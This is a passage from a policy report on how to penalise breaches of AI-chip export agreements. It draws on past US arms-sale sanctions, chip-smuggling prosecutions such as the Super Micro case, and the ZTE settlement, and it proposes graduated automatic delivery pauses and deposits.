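The Reagan administration chose a much narrower penalty for Israel. In July 1982 it told Congress that Israel may have broken its terms in Lebanon, where Israeli forces had used American cluster munitions in populated areas. These weapons scatter small bombs over a wide area, and some don't explode until a civilian disturbs them. The administration suspended new shipments of cluster munitions that month and lifted the suspension in 1988. It never declared Israel ineligible for other weapons. In January 2007 the State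 Department told Congress that Israel may have violated the terms again by using cluster munitions in Lebanon in 2006, but announced no penalty.

In February 2019 CNN reported that Saudi Arabia and the UAE had passed American weapons, including mine-resistant armoured vehicles, to militias in Yemen. Some of the vehicles had reportedly reached the Houthis, whom both countries were fighting. The State Department and the Pentagon investigated, but according to press reports in 2020 they closed their inquiry into the UAE without a penalty. In May 2020 the administration notified Congress of a possible sale to the UAE of up to 4,569 more mine-resistant vehicles, for $556 million. GAO later found that the State Department could not show it had investigated possible misuse in Yemen, which suggests that the problem went beyond these vehicles.

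In May 2024, during Israel's war in Gaza, the State Department told Congress it was "reasonable to assess" that Israel had used American weapons in ways inconsistent with international humanitarian law. But it reached no firm conclusion about individual strikes and accepted Israel's assurances as credible, so most deliveries continued. President Biden did hold back a shipment of 2,000-pound and 500-pound bombs that month because of Israel's planned offensive in Rafah. He released the smaller bombs in July, and President Trump released the larger ones in January 2025.

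Turkey received the only broad penalty among these cases, and Congress forced the President to accept it. American sanctions over Turkey's S-400 missiles were narrower and applied mainly to its arms procurement agency.

### Chip prosecutions

The largest American chip case concerns servers from the California company Super Micro. In March 2026 the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* announced charges against a co-founder of the company, a manager in its Taiwan office and a contractor. Prosecutors allege that the three conspired to send servers with restricted Nvidia chips to China through a company in Southeast Asia. That company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. They allege that at least $510 million of the servers went to China in a few weeks of spring 2025, but they have not given the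 total.

At $25,000 per H100, $510 million would buy about 20,000 chips, with the processing capacity of roughly 8,000 GB300s. The true number is uncertain because servers contain other expensive parts and some held newer chips, but even half that capacity would exceed the 3,200 GB300s suggested earlier as a significant quantity for yearly inspections. If the allegation is true, a buyer could divert a dangerous amount of compute long before the next annual visit.

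The contractor, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty on 8 October to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). He is due to be sentenced in September 2027 (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). The co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, has pleaded not guilty, and the Taiwan manager has not appeared in court. Super Micro is not a defendant. In August the company denied that anyone now in its senior management had known of the scheme and said it was cooperating with the investigation (Constantin, 2026).

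Supermicro had broken export rules before. In 2006 it pleaded guilty to illegally exporting computer parts to Iran and paid a criminal fine of $150,000 (Gerut 2026, *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers to China*).

Prosecutors have brought several smaller cases:

- In November 2025 they charged four people in Florida with conspiring to export Nvidia chips to China, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology*.
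- In December 2025 they announced a case over exports and attempted exports of $160 million in H100s and H200s. A Texas company and its owner had already pleaded guilty.
- In March 2026 they charged three more people, who allegedly sought millions of dollars' worth of chips for China, according to the Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*.
- This autumn they arrested the owner of a California technology company over more than $300 million of servers, according to Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*.

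Taiwan has also started to prosecute. In August its prosecutors charged nine people, including one from Nvidia and two from Super Micro, with illegally exporting AI servers to China, according to the Associated Press' *Taiwan Charges 9 Over Illegal AI Server Exports to China* (2026). Taiwan makes most advanced AI chips, so its courts could make American export controls considerably more effective.

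### Slower action against Megaspeed

A case against a larger buyer has moved more slowly. BIS began investigating Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, in 2024 for possible export violations. The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said in a joint statement on 16 November that investigators asked Nvidia in May 2025 for its sales records. The next month Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and BIS agents inspected the company with Singaporean police. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

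No charges had been made public by 1 December 2026, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). Singapore's government asked the United States for help in September 2025 and has said it received little. Megaspeed may have done nothing illegal. Nvidia cut off sales to it within weeks of the request for records, while the criminal investigation has lasted more than a year. A contract that lets a supplier pause deliveries during an investigation would be useful, because the supplier could act on much less proof than a prosecutor needs.

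BIS has also made little use of its blacklist, the Entity List. The Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Presses Trump Administration* (2026) complained in July that BIS had added nobody to the list since 9 October 2025, and that the Commerce Department had lost about a fifth of its staff. Fines have risen, however, while the government has slowed its training and outreach for exporters, according to CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026).

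The two departments say fines rose eighteen-fold compared with the Biden administration, but do not explain how they calculated this. They probably do not mean total fines, because in 2023 BIS fined the American company Seagate $300 million for selling hard drives to Huawei, and eighteen times that fine alone would be $5.4 billion. The departments also report 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations under President Trump.

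### The senators' demand for a pause

Four days after the Super Micro indictment became public, Warren and the Republican senator Jim Banks wrote to the Commerce Department, urging it to pause and review every active licence for advanced Nvidia chips going to China or to intermediaries in Southeast Asia (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). Under their proposal, BIS would reauthorise a licence only after checking the end user in person and confirming that Nvidia had strengthened its compliance programme. The senators also wanted licences for future sales to those intermediaries to be revoked automatically after a verified breach.

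They also asked whether Nvidia's leaders had misled officials by denying evidence of diversion. Jensen Huang, who made such a denial in May 2025, resigned as chief executive in November, according to PBS News' *What we know after Jensen Huang's resignation as Nvidia's CEO* (2026).

BIS does not seem to have paused licensing for China. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that BIS approved licences for these chips between December 2025 and May 2026, so the approvals continued after the senators' letter. The records list the chips as approved but not shipped. BIS tightened its rules for Southeast Asia in November, when it began to require licences for Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Foreign companies that help customers evade that rule also risk being added to the Entity List and temporarily banned from exports. The senators got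 some of the controls they wanted, but eight months after their letter and apparently without a pause on existing licences.

### Why allies are harder to punish

A President who penalises an ally may lose bases, intelligence or votes at the United Nations, a risk prosecutors don't face when they charge a contractor. Turkey's response in 1975 was a damaging example. Penalising an ally is also harder legally, because a penalty under section 3 usually requires the President to accuse the ally in writing.

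The U.S. government also tends to be more lenient with companies it needs. Large companies often settle by paying a fine, while the people who arranged the shipments face prison. This may be reasonable if senior managers did not know about the scheme, but it gives suppliers less reason to look closely at profitable customers.

Humain and G42 share features of both groups. BIS could revoke the licences of state-owned Humain as easily as those of a small trading company. But the diplomatic damage would be closer to that of suspending arms sales to Saudi Arabia, especially if the kingdom was hosting American forces or negotiating with Israel at the time. Judging by past cases, Washington would probably deal with a first violation privately and let most of the chip shipments continue.

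### Agreeing penalties in advance

A chip agreement could make penalties more likely by specifying them before anyone breaks the terms. BIS tried this with the Chinese telecoms company ZTE, which admitted in 2017 to illegal exports to Iran and agreed to pay $892 million. The settlement included a seven-year ban on receiving American goods, which would stay suspended as long as ZTE kept its promises. In April 2018 BIS found that ZTE had lied about disciplining its staff and activated the ban. ZTE, which depended on American chips, stopped its main operations within a month.

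President Trump then intervened, and BIS lifted the ban in July in return for a $1 billion fine, another $400 million in escrow, a new board and outside compliance monitors. The penalty prepared in advance had forced ZTE to negotiate, but it was so severe that Washington kept it for only three months. Smaller steps would be easier to maintain, and the table shows a possible scale of such steps for a site with 100,000 GB300s.

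| Event | Response | How the buyer can end it |
|---|---|---|
| A late report or a few missing chips | More inspections, and 30 days to explain | Account for the chips |
| A refused inspection, or more than 1,000 missing chips | An automatic pause of up to 90 days in new deliveries | Allow a full inventory |
| More than 3,200 missing chips, or chips in the hands of a banned user | A longer automatic pause and the loss of a deposit | Recover the chips or prove their destruction, and accept stricter controls |
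| The government orders a diversion or seizes a site | The President decides whether to end the agreement | Negotiate a new agreement |

A 90-day pause would be a moderate penalty. If world compute grows 2.6-fold a year, it grows by about 27 per cent in a quarter, so the share held by a buyer that received no new chips would fall by about a fifth. The buyer could recover the lost share later if it cooperated. A deposit would add a financial cost. QAI's allocation of 100,000 chips would cost between $2.5 billion and $6.3 billion at the prices assumed earlier, so a 5 per cent deposit would be $125 million to $315 million.

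Fines work best against people who want money. Let V be the value of a diverted shipment, m the smuggler's profit as a share of that value, and p the chance of punishment. A fine of twice the value makes smuggling unprofitable on average if:

p × 2V > m × V, or p > m / 2

With a profit of 20 per cent, the chance of punishment has to exceed only 10 per cent to deter a violation. A government that wants chips for a military programme would care much less about this calculation, and the threat of losing future deliveries would probably deter it more.

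Diplomats have good reason to dislike automatic penalties, which they cannot delay or trade for a concession. When India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, a 1994 law required President Clinton to cut off arms sales, most aid and government credit, and gave him no power to waive the penalties. Pakistan was an important buyer of American wheat, and by July Congress had exempted credit for food. In October, Congress gave the President wider power to waive the sanctions.

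Automatic penalties can also discourage officials from declaring a violation. From 1985, American aid to Pakistan depended on the President certifying each year that the country had no nuclear explosive device. Presidents Reagan and George H. W. Bush kept certifying this until 1989, despite growing evidence about Pakistan's bomb programme. When Bush stopped in 1990, the United States withheld 28 F-16s that Pakistan had already largely paid for. The two governments did not settle the dispute over the money until 1998.

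The senators' proposal for automatic revocation could create the same problem, because officials who feared the consequences might hesitate to verify a breach. A short pause in deliveries is safer, because BIS could start it after a refused inspection or a failed chip count without accusing the buyer's government of anything. The President could end the pause early by giving Congress his reasons in writing. This would leave him room for diplomacy but reverse the default in section 3 of the AECA, under which deliveries continue until he decides to stop them. The agreement should also specify who keeps the buyer's payments and who stores the undelivered chips during a pause, so that a dispute like the one over Pakistan's F-16s does not last longer than the chips are useful.
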